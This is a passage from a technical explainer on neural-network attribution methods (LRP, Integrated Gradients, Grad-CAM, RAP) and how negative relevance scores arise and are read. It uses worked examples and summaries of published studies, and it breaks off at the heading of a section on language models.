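For t = 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the positive-only rule (β = 0) needs about 185 copies. With β = 1 and 16 layers, the published range raises this to about 2·10^21, so the guarantee has no practical value. The guarantee is also weak for β = 0, because the scores of roughly 50,000 pixels sum to 1, and an error of 0.1 in one of them is about 5,000 times the average score.

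Actual heatmaps vary far less than these limits allow. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues took two separate sets of copies, averaged the heatmaps in each set, and measured the distance between the two averages. They published each result relative to the gradient. From the figures in the supplement, we can calculate how much farther apart the averages with 100 copies per set were at β = 1 than at β = 0.

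| Network | Added noise | Changed colours |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 3.3 times | 1.9 times |
| ResNet-50 | 6.3 times | 11.7 times |
| Swin-V2-Tiny (a transformer) | 7.3 times | 9.5 times |

The distances show that allowing negative contributions made the averages less stable by a factor of about 2 to 12, not billions, although the distances do not measure P and N directly.

The averages for the gradient were farther apart than those for either setting of β, by factors of about 70 (ResNet-50 with added noise and β = 1) to about 250,000 (Swin-V2-Tiny with changed colours and β = 0). Much of this difference is due to the different scales of the scores. After Binder and colleagues rescaled the averages to the same length, the positive-only rule still did better than the gradient, but with added noise the gradient did better than β = 1 on all three networks. In the September 2025 version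 of the paper, the result for noise with 100 copies was the opposite, so the comparison with β = 1 seems to depend on details of the experiment.

On EfficientNet, the gamma rule's averages with γ = 1000 and added noise were slightly farther apart than the gradient's for sets of 25 copies and about 2.5 times as far apart for sets of 100. The distance between averages normally halves when the number of copies quadruples, so for the gamma rule it hardly shrank. A few copies with denominators close to 0 could cause this, because their huge scores would dominate the mean. According to the 2025 paper, the experiments did not test whether the condition on γ held.

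The version that Binder and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026 includes lifted gamma, a variant that tunes γ automatically. With a setting of 1000 on EfficientNet, it brought the averages more than a thousand times closer together. With 25 noisy copies, it brought them about 22 times closer on the Swin transformer but made almost no difference on ResNet-50, where the ordinary gamma rule was already stable. In the supplement, very large values of β and very small values of γ made the scores less faithful in tests that removed the most relevant pixels first.

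### The price of allowing only positive contributions

The positive-only rule restores every bound for a positive output. Its shares lie between 0 and 1, so the absolute mass can't grow. But such shares also reduce the effect of the last layers on the heatmap. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), the study behind the last-layer randomisation test described earlier, explains this with a theorem about products of matrices.

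Suppose every layer has two neurons, A and B. A passes 70% of its relevance to the A below it and 30% to the B below it. B passes 40% to the A below it and 60% to the B below it. The table shows the relevance of A and B when all the relevance starts in one of them.

| Layers passed | Starting in A | Starting in B | Difference in A's relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.30 |
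| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. After ten layers, the difference is about 0.000006, so the starting point no longer affects the pattern. The factor can't exceed 1 if all shares are non-negative and sum to 1. If A passes on shares of 2 and −1, as LRP-0 allows, the factor is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 and differences grow. Negative shares let scores exceed the total, but they also mean that a change near the output can still affect the scores at the inputs.

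In the general case, Sixt and colleagues write each layer's shares as a matrix. They prove that the product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix as the number of matrices grows. A rank-1 matrix turns any starting relevance into the same pattern at a different scale. The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Real networks have finitely many layers, so the theorem describes a tendency for them. In simulations by Sixt and colleagues, the products approached rank 1 exponentially fast. Convolutions slow the convergence because they pass relevance only to nearby positions. With 1-by-1 kernels, the convergence stays within each position.

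Experiments on trained networks showed the effect. On the image classifier VGG-16, the positive-only heatmaps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical after rescaling. For 200 images per network, Sixt and colleagues also replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with random numbers, passed these back to the input and compared the directions of the resulting heatmaps. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the heatmaps converged for every method they tested that replaces the gradient with its own backward rule, except DeepLIFT.

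Allowing some negative relevance was not enough to prevent this convergence. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged, and even α = 5 converged considerably on ResNet-50. Large enough values of α stopped the convergence but produced noisy heatmaps. LRP-0 avoids the problem because it behaves like the gradient, and DeepLIFT avoids it because positive and negative relevance affect each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues changed DeepLIFT to keep the two separate, it converged too. Since the rest of the method stayed the same, this is good evidence that mixing the signs matters.

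Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer another explanation for heatmaps that hardly change when the weights are randomised. They argue that discarding negative terms makes the heatmap resemble the input. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between the two, taken before the final multiplication by the input. In the example at (2, 1), the gradient (3, −3) has a cosine of 0.32 with the input. Dividing the positive-only scores (3, 0) by the inputs gives (1.5, 0), which has a cosine of 0.89.

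Zheng and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, enough neurons and random weights with no preferred direction, the heatmap becomes approximately proportional to the input, so new random weights produce the same picture. They conclude that such heatmaps represent the input information a model uses, not a score for each input. But a random network produces this pattern whatever it computes, so we can't infer from the pattern alone what a trained model uses.

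Part of the insensitivity may come from the randomisation test itself. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work by Binder and others, which found that randomising a network from the output downwards usually preserves the scale of its activations, so strongly active neurons still contribute most. The 2025 paper by Binder and colleagues also attributes the insensitivity to the bounds on the scores, which don't depend on the weights. This explanation is less convincing because a bound limits the size of the scores but not their pattern, so scores between 0 and 1 could still move from the cat to the dog.

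### The "paradox of conservation"

Cancellation can also remove most of the absolute mass. Suppose two neurons have relevances of 6 and −6. The first passes 60% of its relevance to x1 and 40% to x2, and the second passes half to each. The inputs then get 3.6 − 3 = 0.6 and 2.4 − 3 = −0.6. The total is 0 before and after, so the layer conserves relevance, but the absolute mass falls from 12 to 1.2.

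*Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation* (Nam and Lee, 2022) describes a similar problem as a paradox of conservation. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, Nam and Lee start with equal amounts of positive and negative relevance for "dog". They pass it back once through the positive weights and once through the negative weights. The two heatmaps look much alike because both depend mainly on how active the neurons are. Subtracting one from the other, as the alpha-beta rule does, preserves the total but cancels much of the relevance. Adding them keeps the directions of the scores but changes the total.

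When the total f is 0, the positive mass P and the negative mass N must be equal because P − N = f, which is consistent with conservation. A heatmap of zeros conserves that total equally well. Nam and Lee say that the masses are equal because they normalise the relevance, but normalising does not always make them equal. For example, dividing (6, −3) by its sum gives (2, −1), which sums to 1, so the masses still differ.

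They also object that the size of the output affects only the scale of the heatmap, and that a negative output merely reverses all the signs. The second objection applies to the alpha-beta rule but not to LRP-0. At (5, 7) in the example, where the output is −6, the alpha-beta rule with β = 1 gives h1 and h2 relevances of −12 and 6. LRP-0 gives them 6 and −12, which correctly shows that h1 raises the output and h2 lowers it.

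Nam and Lee address this by defining the evidence for a class as the amount by which positive attributions outweigh negative ones. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation With Attribution Equilibrium*, the later published version, keeps this definition. In the 2022 version, the user chooses how much positive attribution counts as evidence, and the method assigns negative scores to the other features. Nam and Lee report better results than existing methods on the image collections PASCAL VOC 2007, MS COCO 2014 and ImageNet. However, several of their tests, such as comparing relevance inside and outside an object, favour scores that fall on the labelled object. If a classifier recognises a boat partly by the water around it, a heatmap that leaves out the water does better on such a test but explains the classifier less accurately.

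## What does a negative score mean?

*Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021) describes LRP scores as positive for pixels that contribute positively to the classification, negative for pixels that contribute negatively, and zero for pixels that have no impact. This is the usual reading, but an input with a score of zero can still affect the output. In the example network at (2, 0), the scores are (6, 0), yet raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 6 to 3.

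Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use completeness to interpret scores. They write that the size of a score is the amount the input contributed to the change from the baseline output, and that its sign shows whether the input contributed to an increase or a decrease. However, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so the −3 for x2 means only that when this method divides the change in this output from this baseline, the share it gives x2 lowers the total.

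A different baseline can reverse the sign of a score. With (0, 3) as the baseline, IG gives (2, 4) at the same input, because the output is lower at x2 = 1 than at x2 = 0 but higher than at x2 = 3.

It is tempting to read more than this into a negative score.

### "Removing it would raise the output"

This is correct for x2 in the example, because setting x2 to 0 raises the output by 3. But setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by only 4, although x1 scores 6. The score is the whole change in x1 multiplied by a slope of 3. If x2 stays at 1, h1 switches off once x1 falls below 0.5, and lowering x1 further raises the output slightly.

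A score can also have the wrong sign for the effect of removing an input. At (3, 5), the output is −6 and the scores are (9, −15), but setting x1 to 0 raises the output to −5. If we reverse the sign of the whole network, x1 scores −9, and removing it lowers the output from 6 to 5. The Shapley value of x1 in the reversed network, with a zero baseline, is also negative, at −4. It averages the effect of adding x1 first, which lowers the output by 9, and adding it second, which raises the output by 1. Removing x1 from the full input undoes only the second change.

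### "It is evidence for another class"

Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit of class A and 5 to the logit of class B. It scores +2 if we explain A's logit. If we explain A's logit minus B's, a linear method gives it 2 − 5 = −3, which is negative because the feature raises B's logit more than A's.

A feature can also have a negative score for class A while raising A's logit relative to B's. For example, a feature that lowers A's logit by 2 and B's by 5 scores −2 for A but +3 for A minus B. A negative score for one logit is therefore not evidence for any other class.

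A feature's score for a single logit can even change sign while the model's predictions stay the same. The softmax uses only differences between logits, so we can subtract the same function from every logit without changing any probability. If the feature equals 1 and we subtract 4 times its value from both logits, its score for A changes from 2 to −2, but its score for the difference between the logits remains −3.

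We could explain the probability instead. With two classes, the probability of A rises whenever the difference A − B rises, so gradient times input gives each feature the same sign for both. With more classes, the chain rule gives

score for the probability of A = p_A · (score for A's logit − sum over all classes k of p_k · score for k's logit)

where p_k is the probability of class k. The feature's effect on A's logit now competes with its average effect on all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a third class, C, whose logit the feature doesn't affect.

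| Probabilities of A, B and C | Score for A's logit | Score for A's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 2 | −0.50 |

The feature counts against A in the second row because B is now a serious competitor.

The choice depends on the question. A's logit suits the question of what contributed to the network's raw score for A. The probability suits a user who acts on the probability itself, as with a medical risk, although its scores become very small when the network is almost certain. The difference answers "why A and not B?", and it is the only one of the three for which a negative score is evidence for B in particular. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) used the difference in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, where they computed a two-output classifier's effective weights by subtracting one output neuron's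 weights from the other's.

### "The sign belongs to the feature"

Suppose someone records u = x1 − 3 instead of x1 and adjusts the biases so that the network computes the same function:

h1 = ReLU(2·u − x2 + 6)

h2 = ReLU(u + x2 + 3)

The input (2, 1) becomes (−1, 1), but the output is still 3 and the gradient is still (3, −3). Gradient times input now gives (−3, −3), so the first feature's score changes from 6 to −3.

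IG gives the same scores if the baseline is u = 0 and x2 = 0. A u of 0 means that x1 is 3, and the output at (3, 0) is 9. The scores are complete because they sum to 3 − 9 = −6, the output for the actual input minus the output for the baseline. IG correctly attributes a fall of 3 to x1 being 2 instead of 3, whereas the original score of 6 came from comparing an x1 of 2 with an x1 of 0.

Changing units can also move a feature's value across a baseline of zero. A temperature of −10 °C is below zero, but the same temperature in Fahrenheit, 14 °F, is above it. Many programs also subtract each feature's average before training, and gradient times input then compares each feature with its average.

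In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested such shifts on handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They made a second network for pixel values between −1 and 0 by changing only the first layer's biases. Both networks classify 98.3% of the digits correctly and have identical outputs and gradients for corresponding images.

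For a pixel with brightness x and slope g, gradient times input gives x·g in the first network and (x − 1)·g in the second. The zero scores therefore move from the black background to the white strokes of the digit, and the score of every grey pixel with a nonzero slope changes sign.

Another experiment added a checkered pattern to every digit, so that the shift varied across the image. The table lists which scores stayed the same.

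| Method | After subtracting 1 from every pixel | After adding a checkered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | no | no |
| LRP (deep Taylor decomposition with a zero root point) | no | no |
| IG, baseline of zeros | no | no |
| IG, baseline filled with the darkest value in the data | yes | no |
| PatternAttribution | yes | yes |

PatternAttribution, an earlier method by Kindermans and others, estimates its root points from the training data's covariance, which a constant shift does not change.

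It is even possible to choose the scores first and compute the shift that produces them. For gradient times input, the formula is

shift = (desired scores) / (gradient) − input

with each operation applied feature by feature. To get (−3, −3) in the example, we need (−1, 1) − (2, 1) = (−3, 0), which is the change from x1 to u. Kindermans and colleagues used this formula to make the heatmap of a digit show a hand-drawn cat. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the heatmaps of every method in the table except PatternAttribution.

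They conclude that a reliable method must satisfy input invariance, which means that transforming the input changes the scores only if it changes the model's behaviour. The experiments don't show that IG's formula fails, because the baseline did not move with the data. If we shift the baseline by the same amount as the input, the difference between them and the gradients along the path stay the same. The scores therefore stay the same for any constant shift, including the cat image. In the example, the baseline x1 = 0 becomes u = −3, and IG gives (6, −3) again. The affine scale invariance that helps to single out IG also assumes that the user converts the baseline.

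This defence requires the user to know what zero stands for, and someone who receives a trained network without a description of its preprocessing may not. Kindermans and colleagues point out that people would notice a cat in the heatmap of a digit, but might not notice a similar distortion in audio or text. They suggest normalising the data to undo the shift, which would repair many of the methods, but they don't consider this a general solution. Gradient times input and LRP-0 have no baseline setting for the user to correct.

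### "The feature is negatively related to the outcome in the world"

A model may need a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so the model has to subtract what is normal at a patient's age to judge whether their blood pressure is unusually high. If normal blood pressure rises with age, age gets a negative weight, even though older patients are no less likely to have the disease.

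Statisticians call age a suppressor variable here. It carries no information about the outcome by itself, but it helps the model cancel noise in another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from a minimal case. The outcome z is 1 or −1, and the features are

x1 = z + η

x2 = η

where η is noise unrelated to z. The model x1 − x2 recovers z exactly. Its output is 1 in both rows of the following table, which shows the scores for two values of the noise.

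| Noise η | Input | Gradient times input, LRP-0, IG and Shapley, zero baseline | PatternAttribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (3, 2) | 3, −2 | 1, 0 |
| −2 | (−1, −2) | −1, 2 | 1, 0 |

The sign of x2's score depends entirely on the noise. In the second row, even x1, the only feature related to the outcome, has a negative score for a positive outcome.

A suppressor's weight doesn't have to be negative either. Haufe and colleagues note that if x1 = z − x2, the best weights for recovering z are 1 and 1. The weight can also be large. When the noise in the two features is only partly correlated, the best weight for x2 is −c·s1/s2 times the weight for x1, where c is the correlation and s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the noise. If c = 0.8 and s1 is three times s2, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in absolute value as the informative feature's. Keeping only the largest scores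 would then favor the suppressor over the informative feature.

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many methods in this setting. The gradient, LRP, IG and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. So does LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. Methods that use the correlations in the data can give the suppressor a score of zero. Pattern, for example, computes the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is 0 for x2 in the table. PatternAttribution multiplies a similar covariance by the weights, and its scores still sum to the output, so completeness doesn't require suppressors to have nonzero scores. But PatternAttribution violates sensitivity (a) here, because x2 scores 0 even when changing x2 alone changes the output.

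### Tests with known suppressors

In the 2021 study, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 data sets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The upper left and lower left of each image contained a signal that depended on the class. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, so the pixels in the upper right could only serve as suppressors. With the strongest signal, linear classifiers reached almost perfect accuracy.

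In heatmaps averaged over many images, LRP, SHAP, LIME and the gradient all highlighted the upper right. In the data set shown in the paper, LRP gave the upper right much more weight than the lower left, which contained the signal without the distractor. Pattern and PatternAttribution separated the two kinds of pixels almost perfectly. They had an advantage, because the study counted a pixel as important only if it was statistically related to the class, and covariance measures exactly that in linear data. The study compared absolute values, so it shows that suppressors get large scores but not whether those scores are positive or negative.

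In nonlinear models, a suppressor's sign can depend on the signal. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, construct an example with two signals, s1 and s2, and noise d:

x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d

The class depends on the sign of s1·s2, which the model computes as (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3). The slope with respect to x3 is s1 − s2. If s1 is 2, s2 is 1 and d is 1, IG with a zero baseline gives x3 a score of 0.5. Swapping the values of the two signals leaves the output at 2 but changes x3's score to −0.5.

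Their remedy, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model near the input and then computes how each feature varies with that model's output in nearby training data. They calculate that x3 gets a score of exactly 0 in this example. But they use the covariances of the whole data set, which differ from those among nearby points. If d has a variance of 1 and the method weights the data by a Gaussian kernel of width 1, x3 still gets 29% of x1's score in the first case. With the plain gradient, the two scores are equal.

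On a benchmark of images with shapes hidden in noise, PatternLocal did significantly better than the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes also moved and rotated and the noise was correlated, it still beat the other attribution methods but did no better than simple edge detectors, which don't use the model. Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs representative training data near each input, and that it may fail on natural photographs, where objects don't line up from one image to the next.

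### Explaining away

Suppressors also arise when two causes have a common effect. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe patients who eat breakfast before a diabetes test. Their blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate intake in grams, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, regardless of what they eat. High carbohydrate intake nevertheless gets negative Shapley values.

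We can see why by working out the best possible prediction, in which the logit for diabetes is 0.4·G − 0.16·C − 43.7. A patient with a glucose of 135 who ate 40 grams has a 98% probability of diabetes. If the patient had the same glucose but ate 100 grams, the probability would be 0.3%, because the breakfast explains the high reading. The negative weight for C is correct for prediction, but it doesn't mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

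Martin and Haufe also note that a negative score does not always indicate a suppressor, because some features really do lower the outcome. The scores alone can't distinguish the two cases. Their alternative requires a diagram of what causes what. It scores C by what C would reveal about diabetes if someone set the glucose level instead of measuring it. A level set this way contains no information about diabetes, so knowing about the breakfast doesn't help interpret it, and C scores 0. These scores describe the relationship between breakfast and diabetes, while the model's logit still falls by 0.16 for every gram.

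A weight can also have the wrong sign when a feature does carry information about the outcome. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a study of how such models represent phrases made of a verb and "up", encountered this in a regression. For two standardised features, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* gives the weight of the one less correlated with the outcome, crediting the formula to Friedman and Wall:

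weight = (r_weak − r_strong·r_12) / (1 − r_12²)

Here r_weak and r_strong are the features' correlations with the outcome, and r_12 is their correlation with each other. If these are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the weak feature's weight is −0.09, even though its correlation with the outcome is positive. The variance inflation factor, the usual diagnostic for correlated features, depends only on r_12, so it is just 1.10 in this case, too low to indicate a problem.

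### Is a suppressor's score a mistake?

Haufe and colleagues argue that nonzero scores for suppressors make attribution methods unsuitable for most of their intended purposes, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or discovering causes of disease. They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. When x1 = z − x2, for example, the model adds the two features, so x2 cancels and the output is statistically independent of x2.

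But that independence holds only while the two features change together. If a clerk enters the wrong age, the recorded blood pressure stays the same and the prediction changes. A nonzero score for age correctly describes how the prediction depends on the recorded age. The score is an error only if the user wanted to know how age relates to the disease.

A negative score can be ambiguous when someone checks a model for discrimination. Wilming and colleagues describe a marker for a disease whose normal level differs between men and women, even though the disease is equally common in both. An accurate model subtracts the normal level for each sex, so sex can get a large negative score for one group. An auditor can't tell from this score whether the model is correcting the marker or treating one sex as healthier. To find out, the auditor has to compare how common the disease is in each group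 and how the marker varies between them.

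## How do practitioners handle negative scores?

People usually colour attribution scores, rank them, group them or discard some of them, rather than reading them as a plain list of signed numbers. Each of these steps requires a decision about how to handle negative scores. The table applies common treatments to the example network's scores at (2, 1), which are (6, −3) for an output of 3.

| Treatment | Result | Sum | What the result no longer shows |
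|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | 6, −3 | 3 | nothing |
| Set negative scores to 0 | 6, 0 | 6 | that x2 lowers the output |
| Take absolute values | 6, 3 | 9 | which input lowers the output |
| Take absolute values, then rescale to the old total | 2, 1 | 3 | which input lowers the output |
| Add the scores as one group | 3 | 3 | that two contributions partly cancelled |
| Take the Euclidean norm of the group | 6.7 | 6.7 | the cancellation, the direction and the total |

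The rescaled absolute values still add up to the output, even though x2's score now has the wrong sign.

### Showing both signs in two colours

Heatmaps that keep the sign usually show positive scores in red and negative ones in blue, with stronger colours for scores further from zero. The opening figure of *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) departs from this convention, using red for high class scores in some panels and blue for evidence for the class in others. The latter panels show how the class score changes when a patch of the image is covered, so a fall in the score means that the patch supported the class.

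The colour scale needs a neutral colour at zero and the same range in both directions. If a program stretches scores from −3 to 6 over the whole scale, an input with a score of 0 falls a third of the way up and looks mildly negative. If it scales positive and negative scores separately, 6 and −3 look equally strong.

A few extreme scores can also make the others invisible on a map. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) recommends capping gradient values at about the 99th percentile, because maps may otherwise be almost entirely black. Capping changes the total, so completeness has to be checked on the uncapped scores.

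Showing positive and negative scores in two colours works less well when positive and negative pixels lie close together. Nam, Gur and colleagues (2020) complain in *Relative Attributing Propagation* that overlapping scores from other methods appear purple. Nam and Lee later left some methods, including Integrated Gradients, out of a visual comparison because their scattered and overlapping scores were hard to judge by eye. Adding up the scores within small patches makes the picture less cluttered and preserves the total, but a patch with scores of 6 and −3 then looks the same as one with 3 and 0.

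### Dropping the negative scores

Selvaraju and colleagues give two reasons for Grad-CAM's final ReLU, which sets negative values to 0. They are interested only in features with a positive influence on the class, and they expect negative pixels to belong to other categories in the image.

In some networks, Grad-CAM's ReLU breaks completeness. If a network averages each of its last feature maps over all positions and passes the averages to a linear layer, the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU sums to the logit, apart from the bias. The ReLU removes the negative mass N and leaves the positive mass P. With position scores of 6 and −3, the sum rises from 3 to 6.

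Selvaraju and colleagues measured the effect on locating objects in ImageNet photographs. They drew a box around the largest connected region with values above 15% of the map's maximum and counted how often the box or the predicted class was wrong.

| Version of Grad-CAM | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| With the ReLU | 59.65% |
| Without the ReLU | 74.98% |
| With the ReLU and absolute gradients | 58.19% |

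The large gap between the first two rows is puzzling, because a threshold of 15% of the maximum already excludes negative values. One possible explanation is that the program rescales the scores before applying the threshold. For example, rescaling 6, 0 and −3 to the range from 0 to 1 gives 1, 0.33 and 0, so the position with no effect passes the threshold. In that case, the ReLU helps by keeping zero scores at zero, and the gap doesn't show that negative scores are worthless.

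Absolute gradients did slightly better still, but Selvaraju and colleagues did not adopt them. The resulting maps looked a little worse, and most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test hardly measures whether a map can tell two classes apart.

For users who want the negative evidence, "Grad-CAM" proposes a second map, computed with the signs of all gradients reversed. It highlights regions whose removal should make the model more confident in the class. With position scores of 6 and −3, the usual map shows (6, 0) and the reversed one shows (0, 3). Subtracting the second from the first recovers the original scores, provided both maps are saved before rescaling.

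*Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) describes cases where the ReLU leaves only zeros in the map for a class. The same would happen to the example network at (0, 1), where the scores are (0, −1). A blank map then means that no feature counted in favour of the class, but readers could easily think that no feature mattered.

Programs also differ in where they drop negative values. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that some implementations use only positive gradients when they compute the weight of each feature map, but still call the method Grad-CAM. Suppose a network has a single feature map with the values 1 and 3 at two positions, and gradients of 2 and −4. Standard Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of −1, which gives scores of −1 and −3, and then sets both scores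 to zero. A program that sets negative gradients to zero before averaging gets a weight of 1 and scores of 1 and 3.

| Version | Weight of the map | Result after the final ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| All gradients | (2 − 4)/2 = −1 | 0, 0 |
| Positive gradients only | (2 + 0)/2 = 1 | 1, 3 |

One program returns a blank map, while the other gives its highest score to the position where a stronger activation would lower the class score. Readers can't tell which result to expect from a report that names only "Grad-CAM", so reports should also specify the software version and where the program removes negative values.

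### Taking absolute values

Absolute values are useful for finding which inputs matter, regardless of sign. Smilkov and colleagues found that whether to keep the sign of gradients depends on the data. Handwritten digits in MNIST are always white, so a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class. On ImageNet, they got clearer pictures with absolute gradients. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, although both are equally good evidence for "ball".

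This argument is about gradients and applies less to contributions. If the baseline is mid-grey, the dark ball's pixels are darker than the baseline, so their change from it is negative. Multiplying this change by a negative gradient gives a positive score. The white ball also gets a positive score, because its change and gradient are both positive. If the baseline is black, black pixels score 0, and taking absolute values doesn't change that.

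The evidence for clearer pictures is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected the maps by eye and point out that there is no ground truth for a numerical evaluation. Selvaraju and colleagues asked crowd workers to identify which of two objects a map explained. The workers were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, and in 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. But the two methods differ in much more than their treatment of signs, so we can't tell from this result whether people understand signed or absolute maps better.

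Ali and colleagues used signed scores to check a film-review classifier for bias. They explained the difference between its positive and negative outputs and ranked the names in the reviews by signed score. "Lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the prediction most strongly towards positive, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" were among those that pushed it most strongly towards negative. Ranking by absolute score would have put both groups at the top of one list and hidden this pattern.

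### Giving the minus sign a new meaning

Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP) produces signed scores that add up, but a negative score means "unimportant" rather than "lowers the output". Nam and colleagues designed RAP to avoid the cancellation between positive and negative relevance in ordinary LRP. They argue that a strongly active neuron should score high because it contributes a lot to the next layer's activity.

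RAP works in three steps:

1. At the last layer, take the absolute values of the neurons' contributions and rescale them to the old total. In the example, the relevance of h1 and h2 changes from (6, −3) to (2, 1).
2. In the layers below, divide each neuron's full relevance among its positive terms. Then give its negative terms an extra amount, equal to the neuron's relevance times the negative terms' share of the total absolute value.
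3. Add up the extra amounts in the layer and subtract the sum in equal parts from all active neurons, which restores the total.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 3 and receives the terms 8, 1 and −6 from three neurons. The positive terms get 2.67 and 0.33, and the negative term gets 3·6/15 = 1.2. The total is then 1.2 too high, so each of the three neurons loses 0.4.

| Term | LRP-0 | RAP |
|---|---|---|
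| 8 | 8 | 2.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.07 |
| −6 | −6 | 0.80 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 |

The neuron that raised the sum slightly now has a negative score, and the one that lowered it a lot has a positive score. Applying the same steps down to the inputs of the example network gives scores of (2.47, 0.53), so x2 gets a positive score although it lowers the output. For images, Nam and colleagues use a different rule at the pixels. Completeness holds in both cases, but the scores no longer separate evidence for the output from evidence against it.

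Nam and colleagues are also among the few to have measured how the treatment of signs affects a comparison of methods. They compared the scores inside and outside a box around the labelled object, using two versions of a metric. The first uses only positive scores and divides their average outside the box by their average inside. The second also counts negative scores, as errors inside the box and as correct outside it. Lower values are better in both versions, and the figures below are for the image classifier VGG-16.

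| Method | Both signs | Positive scores only |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | 0.252 | 0.341 |
| LRP alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.616 | 0.524 |
| Gradient times input | 0.989 | 0.691 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.069 | 0.427 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.230 | 0.827 |

Guided backpropagation does much worse than the alpha-beta rule when the test counts negative scores, and better when it ignores them. RAP ranks first in both cases. But counting negative scores in this test assumes that they should mean "not part of the object", which is RAP's own definition. For Integrated Gradients, a negative score inside the box around the object can be correct, because part of a dog can lower the logit for "dog".

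The same assumption affects another of their tests, in which they zeroed as many as 4,000 pixels, starting with those that had the most negative scores. Accuracy hardly changed with RAP's scores, whereas it fell rapidly with those of other signed methods. But if a method gives negative scores to pixels that lower the output, zeroing its most negative pixels should have a large effect. To find the pixels that matter least according to such a method, we have to start with the scores closest to 0.

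### Combining the components of a word

A language model represents a token as a vector with hundreds of components, and an attribution method gives each component a score. Ali and colleagues define a token's score as the dot product of its vector and the gradient, which is the sum of the component scores. The sum preserves completeness but hides any cancellation between positive and negative component scores. If x1 and x2 in the example were two components of one token, the token would score 3, and so would a token with component scores of 103 and −100.

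A norm avoids this cancellation because it treats every component score as positive. The Euclidean norm of (6, −3) is √45, or about 6.7, and the sum of the absolute values is 9. Neither number matches the output, and a reader can't tell from either one whether the word raises or lowers it.

Another problem is that norms of component scores depend on the axes of the word vector. These axes are usually arbitrary, because we can rotate them and adjust the next layer's weights without changing the function. Rotating them by 45 degrees changes the example as follows.

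| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | 2, 1 | 2.12, −0.71 |
| Gradient | 3, −3 | 0, −4.24 |
| Component scores | 6, −3 | 0, 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 |
| Euclidean norm | 6.7 | 3 |
| Sum of absolute values | 9 | 3 |

The cancellation disappears, although the model computes the same function. Only the sum is independent of the axes, so it is the safer measure of a word's contribution. The norm of the gradient itself measures how sensitive the output is to a word, and it is 4.24 with either set of axes. But it is a rate of change, so there is no reason to expect the norms for different words to add up to the output.

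### Ranking for different purposes

In their tests of word rankings, Ali and colleagues added words by signed score, highest first, but removed them by absolute score, smallest first.

Suppose the example network had a third input with a score of 0.1. If we added inputs in order of signed score, it would come between x1 and x2. To change the output as little as possible, we would remove the third input first, which should lower the output by about 0.1. Starting with the lowest signed score would instead remove x2 first and raise the output by 3.

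Mixing up these orders can make a good method look bad. Ranking by signed score puts the strongest evidence against the class at the bottom, below inputs with no effect, so being in the bottom 10% does not mean an input is unimportant. Even inputs with small absolute scores can matter as a group, because their scores can add up and removing many of them can change the slopes on which the scores depend.

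### Signs inside language models

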